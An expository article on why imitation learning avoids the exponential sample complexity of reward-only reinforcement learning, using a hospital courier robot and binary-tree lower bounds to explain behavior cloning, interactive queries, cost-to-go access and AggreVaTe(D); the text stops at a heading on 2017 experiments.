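# Why Imitation Learning Avoids the Exponential Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning, and What Its Polynomial Bounds Depend On

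## Reward, demonstrations and how learning cost is counted

In imitation learning, a program learns a task from the behavior of an expert that can already do it. The expert may be a person, a slow but careful piece of software, or another trained model. In reinforcement learning, the program learns without an expert, by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, that measures how well they went. On some tasks, a learner that has only the reward needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length of the task. A learner with access to an expert can often succeed with a number that grows as a fixed power of that length, or does not grow at all. These comparisons depend on what the learner may observe and what counts as one piece of data, and researchers have defined both in several ways.

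### The decision process

A courier robot carrying a parcel across a hospital might pass 20 junctions and pick one of 3 corridors at each. A single trip would then have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of choices.

Theorists model a task like this as an episodic Markov decision process. At each step h, the robot is in a state x, which includes everything that affects what happens next, such as which junction it is at, which doors are open and how much battery remains. It takes an action a, and a reward function r gives the reward for that step. A lift may be out of order or a crowd may block the way, so a transition rule P gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the route the robot took to get there. "Episodic" means that the trip ends after a set number of decisions, the horizon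 H, and a new one begins. Here H = 20 and the number of actions A is 3. A trajectory is the record of one episode, with its states and usually its actions. In the settings that matter here, the learner does not know P.

A policy π is a rule for acting: it assigns to every state an action or, if the policy is stochastic, a probability for each action. The quality of a policy is its expected total reward,

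J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H],

where the average runs over the chance events in the hospital and any randomness in the policy itself. A finer quantity, the value function Q, applies to a single choice. Q(x, a) is the reward that the robot can expect from this point on if it takes action a in state x and follows π afterwards. Suppose the reward is 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 otherwise, and π is the policy of an experienced porter. At junction 7 the porter would go on to deliver with probability 0.9 after the left corridor and 0.6 after the middle one, while the right corridor ends at a locked loading dock. The three Q values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0. Some authors work with costs in place of rewards and call the same kind of quantity the cost-to-go, in which case low numbers are good.

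### Reward range, and the expert as the standard

The reward range R is the largest total reward that an episode can give. In the sparse version of the courier task, the robot earns a single point at the end if the parcel arrives, so R is 1. In a dense version, it earns up to one point at each of the 20 junctions, say for getting through without holding up a patient's bed, so R is 20. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points to mathematics problems set to a language model as a sparse case. The model may write thousands of words, each one a decision, but the answer is only graded right or wrong, so R is 1 however long the answer is.

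Keeping R separate from H matters because a longer task with dense rewards is harder both because it has more decisions to get right and because it has a larger total reward to lose. The distinction also matters when comparing results across papers. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) leaves R as a free parameter, while *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) scales all rewards so that no episode totals more than 1. Converting a bound from the second convention to the first means replacing the permitted error ε with ε/R. A requirement of 1/ε² episodes becomes R²/ε², which is 400 times as many for the dense courier task.

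The error is the performance gap, J(expert) − J(learner). It measures the learner against the expert, not the best possible policy; Foster and colleagues stress that their expert can be any policy. If the porter delivers 90 percent of parcels and a perfect courier would deliver 97, a robot that delivers 88 has a gap of 0.02 and counts as a success. Real experts are often suboptimal by design. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), the expert is an optimization program that returns the best solution it has found within 30 seconds. The gap can even be negative. In *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) trained learners that outperformed a suboptimal expert, though they gave those learners more than demonstrations.

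### What the learner gets from the expert

The weakest form of access shows the expert's states without the actions. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that learns a task just by watching an expert perform it. For the courier, this means camera footage of the porter at each junction. The robot sees where the porter ended up but not which of its own commands would have taken it there, so it has to try commands to find out. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) proves that learning from an expert's states is impossible without such practice, even with unlimited expert data.

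With demonstrations, the learner receives complete trajectories, each listing 20 junctions and the corridor the porter took at each one, but no rewards. It can train without entering the hospital. Behavior cloning, the standard method here, uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state. A fixed set of demonstrations covers only the places where the porter goes, so a robot that takes one wrong turn may reach a place the data do not describe and err again. This problem is known as compounding errors.

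Interactive imitation addresses this by letting the learner choose where it gets labels. The robot makes the trip under its own policy, and the porter says which corridor he would have taken at each junction it reached, including junctions he would never have visited. The equivalent in language models is on-policy distillation, where a student model writes an answer and a teacher model supplies what it would have written at each point. Interactive access is at least as strong as demonstrations if the porter answers before the robot moves, because the robot can then follow every answer and so produce a demonstration.

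A porter who says "left" at junction 7 doesn't tell the learner that the middle corridor is a tolerable mistake and the right one a disaster. With access to cost-to-go values, the learner gets this information as the numbers 0.9, 0.6 and 0. Sun and colleagues describe how to estimate such values when no formula gives them. The robot starts in the given state and takes the action being tested, the expert steers for the rest of the episode, and the costs are added up. One run gives a noisy estimate that is correct on average. The expert can also be a solver that is too slow to use after training, or one that relies on information available only during training, such as the correct answer. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (2018) shows that if the values are those of an optimal policy, the learner doesn't need to plan ahead, because the best action is the one with the lowest cost-to-go in the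 present state.

The ordering by strength does not show that cost-to-go access requires someone to measure the reward. Much of the appeal of imitation is that nobody has to. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) remark in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that a learner who can query actions but sees no rewards has no clear way to estimate the expert's values directly. They also describe two settings that do not fit into this ordering. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner has demonstrations and either can practice in the environment or knows its transition rule, but cannot ask the expert anything further. In what they call reinforcement learning with expert advice, the learner practices, asks for actions and sees rewards.

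### Policy classes and the logarithm

A learner searches a limited set of policies, called the policy class Π, such as all those that a neural network of a given design can express. A larger class is more likely to contain a good policy but takes more data to search. For a finite class, the amount of data needed typically grows with log |Π|, the logarithm of the number of policies, which makes enormous classes usable.

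The reason is that one set of demonstrations tests every policy at once. Since each demonstration records what the porter did, the learner can check on paper whether any given policy would have done the same, without running it. Take deterministic policies, and call a policy's disagreement rate the share of the porter's trips on which it would have differed from him at least once. For a single policy fixed in advance, the rate measured on n independent demonstrations misses the true rate by more than u with probability at most 2e^(−2nu²), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that this happens to any policy in the class is at most |Π| times as large. To push that chance down to δ, it is enough to have

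n = log(2|Π|/δ) / (2u²).

The probability of a misleading sample falls exponentially with n, so a modest increase in n is enough to handle a much larger |Π|. With u and δ both at 0.05, a class of a thousand policies requires about 2,100 demonstrations, a class of a million about 3,500, and a class of a billion about 4,900. The formula does not include the number of possible states, which may be infinite, as Foster and Rakhlin (2023) point out in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*. Their account of finite classes relies on this argument. For infinite classes, other measures of complexity replace log |Π|.

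The learner needs far fewer demonstrations if the class contains the expert's policy, an assumption called realizability. It can then discard any policy that disagrees with a deterministic expert even once, because the expert's own policy never will. A policy that disagrees on a share u of trips has probability at most e^(−nu) of matching all n demonstrations, so n = log(|Π|/δ)/u is enough to eliminate all such policies with probability 1 − δ. For the class of a million policies, that is about 340 demonstrations instead of 3,500.

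Realizability can hold when a language model learns from a teacher of the same architecture. It tends to fail when a small model learns from a large one, or when a human driver sees things that the car's sensors miss. In reinforcement learning without an expert, Li uses the term differently, for a class that contains an optimal policy. Viano and colleagues assume instead that the learner's class of value functions contains the expert's Q, which can be a much weaker assumption than being able to represent the expert's policy.

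Even so, log |Π| can be large, and it can grow with the horizon H, so a bound with no explicit H may still depend on H through the policy class. If the robot distinguishes 50 kinds of junction and applies one rule throughout the trip, there are 3⁵⁰ deterministic policies and log |Π| is about 55. If it may use a different rule at each of the 20 steps, log |Π| is 20 times as large, about 1,100.

### Four things called samples

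The calculations above counted demonstrations, each of them a whole trip. There is a good reason for this unit: the 20 decisions within a trip depend on one another, so they do not amount to 20 independent pieces of evidence. But other authors count single decisions, and the figures then look very different. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* reports a dataset of 4,000 simulated episodes that holds about 400,000 labeled state-action pairs. Either number could go by the name of sample size. (To add to the confusion, H in that work stands for the number of episodes.)

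Expert queries, in which the learner asks an expert what to do, need a separate count. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, distinguish between asking the expert to label an entire trajectory and asking about one state. H single-state queries can replace one trajectory query. They also allow an interactive label to cost C times as much as a label in an existing demonstration, with C at least 1. If C is 3, a budget that buys 100 demonstrations of the courier task, or 2,000 labeled decisions, buys 666 interactive labels. The choice of unit can change which method appears more efficient. Li and Zhang prove that interaction has an advantage when they count states, in a setting where counting trajectories shows no advantage in general.

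Environment episodes are the learner's own attempts, whether or not an expert is watching. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) counts them separately from demonstrations, with a symbol for each, because more of one can sometimes make up for less of the other. The unit also varies. Li counts each episode as one sample when the learner must play from a starting state, but each transition as one sample when a simulator lets it try any action in any state. Simulating one episode takes H transitions.

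| Access to the expert | What one record holds | What the learner spends |
|---|---|---|
| States only | A junction the porter reached | Demonstrations without actions, and its own episodes |
| Demonstrations | A junction the porter reached and the corridor he took | Demonstrations |
| Interactive queries | A junction the robot reached and the corridor the porter would take | Its own episodes, and up to 20 queries in each |
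| Cost-to-go values | A junction the robot reached and the expected result of one corridor | Its own episodes, and up to 3 queries per junction |

The 3 in the last row is the number of actions, A. Li observes that A value queries can replace one action query, because a learner that asks for the value of every action in a state can work out which one the expert would take. This works as long as the expert takes the action that is best by its own values. If it doesn't, the learner finds a better action than the expert's.

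Computation is the last of the four, and an algorithm that needs little data can still need a lot of it. Some of the algorithms with the best guarantees keep a separate weight for every policy in the class. The data they need grows with log |Π|, but their running time grows with |Π|, which makes them impractical for the courier's 3⁵⁰ policies. Sun and colleagues, in their work on learning from observation, measure computation by the number of calls to standard optimization routines and require that number to be polynomial too. The expert can also need a lot of computation. If each of the 400,000 labels in the dataset above had taken the full 30 seconds, a single machine would have needed 139 days to produce them.

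## Why learning from reward alone can take exponentially many episodes

The courier robot gets a reward of 0 whether it went wrong at the first junction or the last, so the reward doesn't show which of its 20 choices to change. Theorists study this difficulty using a tree in which only one path leads to a reward, an environment with no chance events and very little structure.

### A tree with one rewarded leaf

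Every episode starts at the root of a tree. At each of H steps, the learner picks one of A actions, and each action leads to a new state that no other path reaches. After H steps, the learner reaches one of A^H leaves. One leaf gives a reward of 1, and every other state gives 0.

With A = 2 and H = 20, there are 1,048,576 leaves. If the reward is equally likely to be at any leaf, a learner that never repeats a path finds it after about 524,000 episodes on average. At one episode a minute, the search takes about a year. With three corridors per junction, as in the courier example, it would take about 3,300 years.

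Searching in a cleverer order does not help. The proof below follows the argument in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019). N is the number of leaves, and the learner plays m episodes before it commits to a final policy.

1. Take a learner that makes no random choices. Until it finds the reward, every episode ends in 0, and the states it passes through follow from its own actions. Nothing it sees depends on where the reward is, so it tries the leaves in the same order wherever the reward is.
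2. In m episodes it reaches at most m leaves. The chance that the rewarded leaf is among them is at most m/N.
3. If the learner misses the reward, every untried leaf is still equally likely to hold it. The final policy can spread its visits over these leaves, but its probabilities of reaching them add up to at most 1. This case therefore contributes at most 1/N to the expected reward.
4. Averaged over the possible positions of the reward, the final policy earns at most (m + 1)/N. A learner that does make random choices is a mixture of learners that don't, so the same limit applies to it. And if the average over positions is this low, at least one position is this bad.

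The best policy earns 1, so a learner needs at least N/2 − 1 episodes, here 524,287, to come within one half of its performance. Du and colleagues show that a learner needs about 0.9N attempts to have a 90 percent chance of finding the leaf.

The bound is so high because an episode that earns no reward rules out only the leaf where it ended. An episode that ends at leaf 7, for example, produces the same record whether the reward is at leaf 5 or leaf 9. If each episode could halve the set of candidate leaves, 20 episodes would be enough. With a dense reward that gave a point for each correct turn, the learner would notice its first wrong turn immediately and could correct it in the next episode, so it would know the whole path after at most 20 episodes. A single demonstration would also reveal the path.

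### Where the factor A^H comes from

Trying every leaf of the tree takes A^H episodes, so the lower bound is nearly exact. A similar upper bound holds in any environment, including those with chance events, when the learner wants the best policy in a finite class Π.

The obvious method is to run each policy many times and average the rewards. With total rewards between 0 and 1, and ε and δ both at 0.05, the earlier calculation from Hoeffding's inequality gives about 3,500 episodes per policy for a class of a million policies, or 3.5 billion episodes in all. The total grows with |Π| instead of log |Π| because data from one policy help little in judging another. *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 1999) points out that two policies may soon choose different actions, after which their trajectories are unrelated.

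Their remedy is the trajectory tree, which requires a simulator that can try any action in any state. The simulator tries every action once in the initial state, then every action once in each resulting state, and so on down to depth H. Any deterministic policy follows one path through the tree, and the rewards on that path are an unbiased sample of the policy's performance. A single tree therefore tests every policy in the class, much as a demonstration does in behavior cloning. The number of trees needed grows only with log |Π|. The class of a million policies again needs about 3,500 trees, but with two actions and 20 steps, each tree takes 2.1 million simulator calls, for a total of 7.3 billion.

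Kearns and colleagues also report essentially the same guarantee without such a simulator. The learner starts every episode at the initial state and picks every action uniformly at random. A short calculation shows why that can work. Take n such trajectories and a deterministic policy π. Keep only the trajectories in which every random action happened to be the one π would have taken, and compute

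Ĵ(π) = (A^H / n) × (sum of the total rewards of the matching trajectories).

At each step the random action matches π with probability 1/A, so a whole trajectory matches with probability 1/A^H. Multiplying by A^H corrects for how rarely this happens, a technique called importance weighting, and makes the estimate right on average for every policy in the class. But the estimate is noisy. Each trajectory contributes either 0 or, very occasionally, a number as large as A^H, and the variance of one contribution can reach A^H. Bernstein's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that takes variance into account, shows that all the estimates are within ε of the truth with probability 1 − δ when

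n = (2 + 2ε/3) · A^H · log(2|Π|/δ) / ε².

Apart from the factor A^H, this is close to the number of samples that supervised learning needs. Only one trajectory in A^H gives information about a given policy, so the learner needs A^H times as many. For a million policies on a two-action task with H = 20, the formula gives about 15 billion episodes, which is more than testing the policies one by one would take. For a billion policies, it gives about 21 billion, while one-by-one testing would take 4.9 trillion.

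Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, states the trajectory-tree bound for A actions, again with a factor of A^H, and uses the tree with one rewarded leaf to argue that no method can avoid this factor in general. The thesis also questions how useful the result is, because a learner that can use the simulator while it acts can plan afresh at each state and come close to the optimal policy without a policy class. The number of simulator calls this takes is also exponential in the horizon. The trajectory-tree method is still useful when the simulator is unavailable at run time or the learner cannot observe the full state.

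### Good features and a known map do not help

Unlike the tree, real tasks usually have patterns that a learner can exploit. Researchers describe these patterns with features, a list of d numbers φ(x, a) for each state x and action a, which might come from the last layer of a neural network. A linear policy has a weight vector θ_h for each step h and takes the action with the highest score θ_h · φ(x, a). In ordinary supervised learning, the number of examples needed to learn a linear rule grows polynomially with d.

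Du and colleagues show that this does not carry over to learning from reward, even when the best policy is exactly linear. Their simplest example has a single feature, which is +1 for a left turn and −1 for a right turn. Setting the weight θ_h to +1 or −1 makes the policy turn left or right everywhere at step h, so wherever the rewarded leaf is, the class contains an optimal policy that reaches it. When H is 20, the class has 2²⁰ distinct policies, so log |Π| is only about 14. The search still takes on the order of 2^H episodes, because the features don't indicate which weights lead to the reward.

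One weakness of this example is that the learner's choices stop mattering once it leaves the right path, since both actions then lead to 0. Theorem 4.3 in the same work removes these ties, for environments with two actions, deterministic transitions and total reward between 0 and 1. In every state, the best action's score exceeds the other's by a fixed margin Δ, and its value exceeds the other's by at least 1/(2 min{H, d}). Margins like this make supervised learning much easier. Yet for any sufficiently small Δ, there is a family of such environments in which every algorithm needs on the order of min{2^H, 2^d} trajectories to return, with probability 0.9, a policy within 1/4 of optimal.

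Du and colleagues first give every leaf a reward of 1/2, minus 1/(2H) for each right turn on the path to it. With H = 20, the leaf reached by 20 left turns has a reward of 0.5, and a leaf reached with seven right turns has a reward of 0.325. With these rewards, turning left is the best action in every state. They then raise the reward of one leaf to 1. This changes the best action only in the states where the path to that leaf turns right, so at most one state per level is an exception to the rule "turn left".

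The features must let a linear rule pick out any such exception. Du and colleagues therefore assign each state a point on a sphere, placed so that a flat surface can separate it from all the other points by a margin. The number of points that fit this way grows exponentially with the dimension d. If d is proportional to H, the sphere can hold all of the roughly 2^H states. With fewer dimensions, it can hold only the states of a shorter tree, which is why the bound contains 2^d as well as 2^H.

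The learner is then back to searching the leaves. An ordinary leaf gives a reward the learner could have calculated in advance, so visiting it rules out only that leaf. A learner that misses the special leaf receives at most 0.5, half the maximum. In many cases the ordinary rewards also lead the learner away from the special leaf, since a learner that makes small improvements will move toward the all-left path.

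The theorem holds even if the learner knows every transition in advance and can start from any state. Not knowing the reward is therefore enough to make the problem exponential, although researchers often attribute the difficulty of reinforcement learning to exploration, the work of finding out where actions lead.

Features that predict values with small errors don't help either. About 11,000 dimensions are enough for a million unit vectors that are all nearly perpendicular to each other, with inner products between −0.1 and 0.1. If each state has one of these vectors as its features, the weights at each level can equal the vector of that level's one good state. The predicted value is then 1 at that state and between −0.1 and 0.1 at the others, where the true value is 0. These features can approximate the Q function of every policy on the tree, but the learner still has to find the rewarding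 leaf to know which weights are correct. Du and colleagues note that vectors drawn at random are almost always this close to perpendicular, so the tree is hard to learn with nearly any features. This result applies to the tree and doesn't show how often the reward in real tasks is hidden so completely.

### Exact value functions and very large action sets

An error of 0.1 matters a great deal. Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 2013 that if the optimal Q function, Q*, is exactly linear in the d features, and both transitions and rewards are deterministic, a learner can act suboptimally in at most d episodes, however many it plays. Each time an episode turns out differently from what the learner predicted, it gains an equation that its earlier data did not imply, and d independent equations determine the d weights. Together with the lower bound on the tree, this implies that features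 able to fit every possible position of the reward exactly would need about 2^H dimensions.

Du and colleagues left open what happens when Q* is exactly linear and there is some randomness. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) showed in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that the learner can still need a number of samples exponential in d or in H, whichever number is smaller, even with a simulator. In their construction, every state has the same actions, and the number of actions is exponential in a power of d. One secret action is best in every state. Taking it ends the search with a reward, while any other action leads a level deeper, where the differences in value are smaller by a constant factor. At the last level, these differences are exponentially small and the rewards are random. The learner can either try exponentially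 many actions to find the secret one or take exponentially many samples at the last level to distinguish the differences from the noise.

This construction needs a large action set, since a learner with two actions would try both. It also needs many steps. When H is 1, a learner can find a good action among any number of them with polynomially many samples in d, because the features let it generalize from one action to another. The same work gives an algorithm that fits values backward from the last step. The number of samples it needs is proportional to H⁵(2d)^(H+1) and does not depend on the number of states or actions. H appears in the exponent because estimation errors multiply from one step to the next.

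Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, reduced the number of actions needed for an exponential lower bound to about min{d^(1/4), H^(1/2)}. Ignoring constants, that is 10 actions for a task with H = 100 steps and d = 10,000 features. The bound is also weaker, at 2 to a power proportional to that same minimum, whereas a two-action tree of the same length has 2¹⁰⁰ leaves. Splitting a choice among A actions into log₂ A yes-or-no choices does not generally avoid the problem, because the intermediate choices need features of their own, and the lower bound implies that no general conversion can keep the number of features small.

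For deterministic transitions and random rewards, Weisz and colleagues prove an upper bound that is polynomial in (dH/ε)^A, where A is the number of actions. For any fixed A, this is polynomial in d, H and 1/ε, but A is in the exponent, so even ten actions can make the bound very large. They left open the case of an exactly linear Q* with random transitions and few actions.

In the 2020 construction, the best action is only barely better than the others near the end of an episode. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows that even when the best action has a clear advantage in every state, a learner without a simulator may need a number of episodes exponential in min{d, H}. With a simulator, that advantage makes a polynomial number of samples enough.

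The example also hides one best action among exponentially many, about a million when d is 4,000. After any other action, the episode effectively ends with probability at least one half. The learner gets information about the best action only by taking it or by reaching the last step, and with H = 20 it gets that far in fewer than one episode in 500,000. A simulator can place the learner directly at the last step, where it can estimate the weights.

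### When reward alone is enough

These results don't show that reinforcement learning takes exponentially many episodes in general. The most familiar exception is a task with few states. Suppose the hospital has 50 junctions and the robot's state is the junction it is at. The robot still has 3.5 billion possible sequences of choices, but they all pass through the same 50 places, so it can use what it learns about a corridor on every later trip through that junction. A complete description of the transitions takes 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 probabilities, and Kakade proves an upper bound on the number of exploration steps needed that is proportional to this count, ignoring other factors such as the horizon.

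Paths in the tree never rejoin after they split. With two actions and H = 20, the tree has 2,097,151 states, and visiting one gives no information about the others. A bound that is polynomial in the number of states still applies, but that number grows exponentially with H.

Having few states does not help every algorithm. Kakade describes a corridor with a goal at one end, in which two of the three actions move the learner away from the goal. A learner that acts at random takes exponentially long to reach the goal, and a method that adjusts its policy only after seeing some reward cannot improve before then. To get the polynomial bound, the learner must keep track of what it has tried and deliberately seek out unfamiliar states.

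Tasks with enormous numbers of states can also be manageable if the states have enough in common. The Bellman rank, which Nan Jiang and co-workers introduced in 2017, is one measure of this. It is defined using a table for each step, with a row for every policy that could bring the learner to that step and a column for every candidate value function. Each entry is the average difference between the candidate's prediction and the sum of the immediate reward and its own prediction for the next state. The Bellman rank is the largest number of linearly independent rows in any of these tables. If it is small, the candidates' errors under a few policies determine their errors under all the others. Du and colleagues list several kinds of task with low Bellman rank, including those in which a small number of hidden states generates complicated observations. Jiang's algorithm learns such tasks from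 polynomially many samples, though it is not computationally efficient. On the tree the rank is exponential, because a wrong prediction at a leaf can be detected only under a policy that reaches that leaf.

Other conditions limit how random the environment is, or let the learner start from states that a good policy would visit. Wang and colleagues prove a polynomial bound that does not depend on the number of actions. The bound holds when Q* is exactly linear, the best action is clearly better than the others, and a policy's shortfall from optimal does not vary too much between the states it visits.

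We can also restrict the policy class and allow any environment. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) introduces the spanning capacity of a class, which is the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at a single step of any deterministic environment. It never exceeds A^H or |Π|. It is 2^H for the one-feature linear policies on the tree, but only H + 1 for the policies that turn left everywhere except in one state. On a tree with H = 20, there are about a million such policies, which together reach only 21 leaves. With a simulator, the spanning capacity determines the number of samples needed, up to factors of log |Π| and powers of H. Without a simulator, some classes with small spanning capacity still need a number of episodes that grows faster than any polynomial.

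## How an expert removes the search

Suppose an expert who knows where the reward is walks through the tree once, and the learner records the walk. With two actions and 20 steps, the record lists 20 states and the correct action in each. The learner can repeat those actions and earn the full reward in its first episode, while a search from scratch takes about 524,000 episodes on average. With three actions, the average search takes 1.7 billion episodes, but the record still lists only 20 states and their actions.

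The argument for this saving has three premises:

1. The record names the right action in each state, so the learner does not have to test the alternatives.
2. The record covers the states that matter, so the learner does not have to find them.
3. A few such records are enough to learn the expert's policy.

The tree satisfies all of them. In other tasks, any of them can fail.

### Labels and states

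A label saves so much work because a reward of 0 doesn't show which choice was wrong. To find out from reward alone whether to turn left at the root, the learner might have to search all 524,288 leaves of a subtree.

The labels have to be for states the learner will need, however. Li considers a learner that can ask the expert about any state but never acts in the environment. It doesn't know where its actions lead, so it can't tell which states those are. It must make a number of queries proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. On the tree, only 20 of the 1,048,575 states that offer a choice lie on the expert's path.

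Du and colleagues similarly attribute the difficulty of reinforcement learning to the learner not knowing which distribution of states to train on. Given that distribution, supervised learning can find a linear policy from polynomially many labeled examples. Demonstrations provide the distribution because their states are the ones the expert visits. Knowing every transition is not enough to determine it. Behavior cloning therefore needs only polynomially many samples on the trees with linear optimal policies, where reward-only learners need exponentially many episodes.

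The expert's action labels are less essential than its states. Sun and colleagues proved that an exponential gap in sample complexity between imitation learning and reinforcement learning remains even when the expert's record omits the actions, a setting called learning from observation.

### Regret with and without cost-to-go

*Deeply AggreVaTeD*, by Sun and colleagues, measures the benefit of an expert by regret, the total extra cost a learner incurs over N episodes compared with the expert. Unlike the performance gap of the final policy, regret includes the mistakes the learner makes during learning. The setting is a binary tree with S states and a random cost at each leaf, and the expert is optimal.

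Any reward-only learner has an expected regret of at least order √(SN) on some problems. The proof uses the multi-armed bandit, in which a player chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts. Sun and colleagues place one machine at each leaf of the tree, so that choosing a path is the same as choosing a machine. Every bandit strategy has a regret of at least order √(number of machines × N) on some set of machines. A learner that did better on the tree would also beat this bandit bound, which is impossible.

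If costs lie between 0 and 1 and we ignore constants, the average regret per episode is √(S/N). On the 20-step tree, which has 2,097,151 states, it takes about 210 million episodes for the average regret to fall to 0.1.

The imitation learner in this comparison uses AggreVaTe, an algorithm introduced in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014). After each episode, the learner receives the exact cost-to-go of both actions in every state it passed through. It then switches to the policy with the lowest total cost-to-go over all states recorded so far.

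Every episode passes through the root, so after the first one the learner has identified the better action there and never needs to enter the other half of the tree again. The second episode starts with that action and reaches the next state on the best path, where the cost-to-go values rule out half of the remaining tree. After at most 20 episodes, the learner has found the whole path. Its regret is of order ln S, about 15 for this tree, and doesn't grow after that. The learner can need as many as 20 episodes because it changes its policy only between them, whereas it would find the path in one episode if it could query the expert before each move.

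This halving argument fails when the cost-to-go values are noisy, for example when each comes from a single run of the expert. One unlucky estimate at the root could make the learner discard the half that contains the best leaf. Sun and colleagues therefore have the learner keep a weight for every path and choose paths at random in proportion to their weights. After each episode, it lowers the weight of a path by a factor that depends exponentially on the estimated cost of the actions that path would take. A path that looks bad becomes unlikely, but later estimates can bring it back. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

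ln S · (√(N ln S) + √(N ln(2/δ))).

The regret now grows with √N, as it does for a reward-only learner, but S appears only inside logarithms. Ignoring constants and the term with δ, the average regret falls to 0.1 after about 310,000 episodes instead of 210 million. The bound excludes the runs that produce the estimates. With two actions in each of 20 states, there are 40 such runs per episode, or about 12 million in all. The method also stores about a million weights, so it reduces the data needed but not the computation.

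### When the expert's policy takes exponentially many labels

The policy class in the proof of the ln S bound contains all 2^S deterministic policies, so log |Π| is about 1.5 million. Under the general formula for behavior cloning, the learner would need millions of demonstrations. One is enough on this tree because the expert visits only 20 states, and the learner never needs to know what to do anywhere else.

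In this version of the problem, the first 20 moves are random, whatever the learner does, and lead with equal probability to any of M = 2²⁰ branches. Each branch has two doors, only one of which leads to a reward of 1. A separate coin flip for each branch decided which door is correct, and the expert knows the correct door in every branch.

A demonstration shows the correct door in one branch and gives no information about the others. After n demonstrations, the chance that a new episode leads to an unfamiliar branch is (1 − 1/M)^n, and there the learner can only guess. The expected performance gap is therefore

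½ (1 − 1/M)^n ≈ ½ e^(−n/M).

To bring this down to 0.05, the learner needs about 2.4 million demonstrations, and the number doubles with each additional random move. Interactive queries and cost-to-go values don't help, because they also describe one branch at a time. A learner with only the reward does as well as the imitator, since one attempt in a branch shows which of its two doors is correct. If each branch held a 20-step tree instead of two doors, the expert would save the learner a long search within every branch, but the number of demonstrations would remain exponential in the number of random moves.

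Li uses a layer of this kind in a proof. The layer has 2^H states, each with an arbitrary correct action, and one state is chosen at random. Standard supervised learning results show that learning these actions takes on the order of 2^H queries, even if each query returns the expert's exact value.

A learner that has only labels therefore needs either a simple policy class or an expert that visits few states to achieve this saving. Suppose the correct door follows one of 1,000 candidate rules, such as "take the door nearer the window". The earlier formula, log(|Π|/δ)/u, gives about 200 demonstrations for u = δ = 0.05, regardless of the number of branches.

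A short calculation bounds how many demonstrations a learner needs when a deterministic expert visits only a small number of states, k. Suppose the learner copies the recorded action wherever it has one. It then behaves exactly like the expert until it reaches a state missing from its n demonstrations. A state that the expert visits with probability p in each episode is missing from all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^n, so it adds at most p(1 − p)^n to the chance that the learner reaches a missing state. This is never more than 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. Summing over the k states and multiplying by the reward range R bounds the expected gap between the expert's reward and the learner's by Rk/(en). With 50 states and a reward range of 1, about 370 demonstrations bring this bound down to 0.05.

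A simple policy class also gives AggreVaTe a guarantee in any environment. If the class contains the expert's policy and total reward is at most 1, Li shows that the algorithm needs on the order of (H²/ε²) · log(|Π|/δ) episodes and A times as many cost-to-go values. For a million policies, 20 steps and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 2.7 million episodes, ignoring constants. For the same class, the reward-only method that acts at random and reweights its trajectories needed about 15 billion episodes, and behavior cloning of a deterministic expert needed about 340 demonstrations.

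### AggreVaTeD

Ross and Bagnell use the example of learning to drive near a cliff to show why cost-to-go matters. A method that only counts disagreements with the expert may learn to drive off the edge, because from then on the expert goes straight and is easy to imitate. Even a crude estimate of the cost-to-go of driving off the edge would be enormous.

In its original form, AggreVaTe runs the current policy up to a random moment, tries one action, and lets the expert finish the episode. This gives one cost-to-go value per episode. The algorithm adds it to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection, which takes longer and longer as the data accumulate. Sun and colleagues adapted it for neural networks. Their version, AggreVaTeD (the D stands for "differentiable"), repeats the following steps:

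1. Run a batch of episodes. At each step, follow the expert with a small probability and the network otherwise. This probability shrinks to zero over the course of training.
2. In each state visited, obtain the expert's cost-to-go for every action. If the actions are continuous, obtain it only for the action taken and correct for how likely the network was to choose it.
3. Adjust the network's parameters to make actions with a low cost-to-go more likely.
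4. Discard the data and start again with the updated network.

At the end, the learner keeps the policy that did best on validation data. For discrete actions, the adjustment follows the gradient

(1/H) Σₜ Σₐ ∇π(a | sₜ) · Q*(sₜ, a),

averaged over the recorded episodes, where π(a | sₜ) is the network's probability of taking action a in state sₜ and Q* is the expert's cost-to-go. The learner moves its parameters in the opposite direction, since it wants to reduce cost.

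REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement learning method, makes a similar update, but it judges an action by the reward that follows when the learner chooses the later actions itself. On the tree, an untrained learner almost never reaches the reward, so every action looks equally bad. If the expert chooses the later actions instead, only the correct action leads to the reward, even at the start of training.

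The guarantees for AggreVaTe require a loss that is convex in the policy's parameters, which means it has no misleading local minima. A neural network's loss is not convex, so Sun and colleagues had to rely on experiments.

### The experiments of 2017

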